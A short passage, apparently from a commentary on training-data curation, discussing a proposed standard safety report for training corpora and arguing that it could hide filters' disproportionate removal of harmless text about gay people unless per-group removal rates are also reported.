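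Maini and colleagues propose that every new training corpus come with a standard safety report. It would show how many documents fall at each level of harmfulness and how often phrases from 14 categories of harmful content appear. A corpus could do well on such a report even if filters had removed most of its text about gay people. Readers could see that loss only if the report also gave the share of harmless documents about each group that the filters removed.
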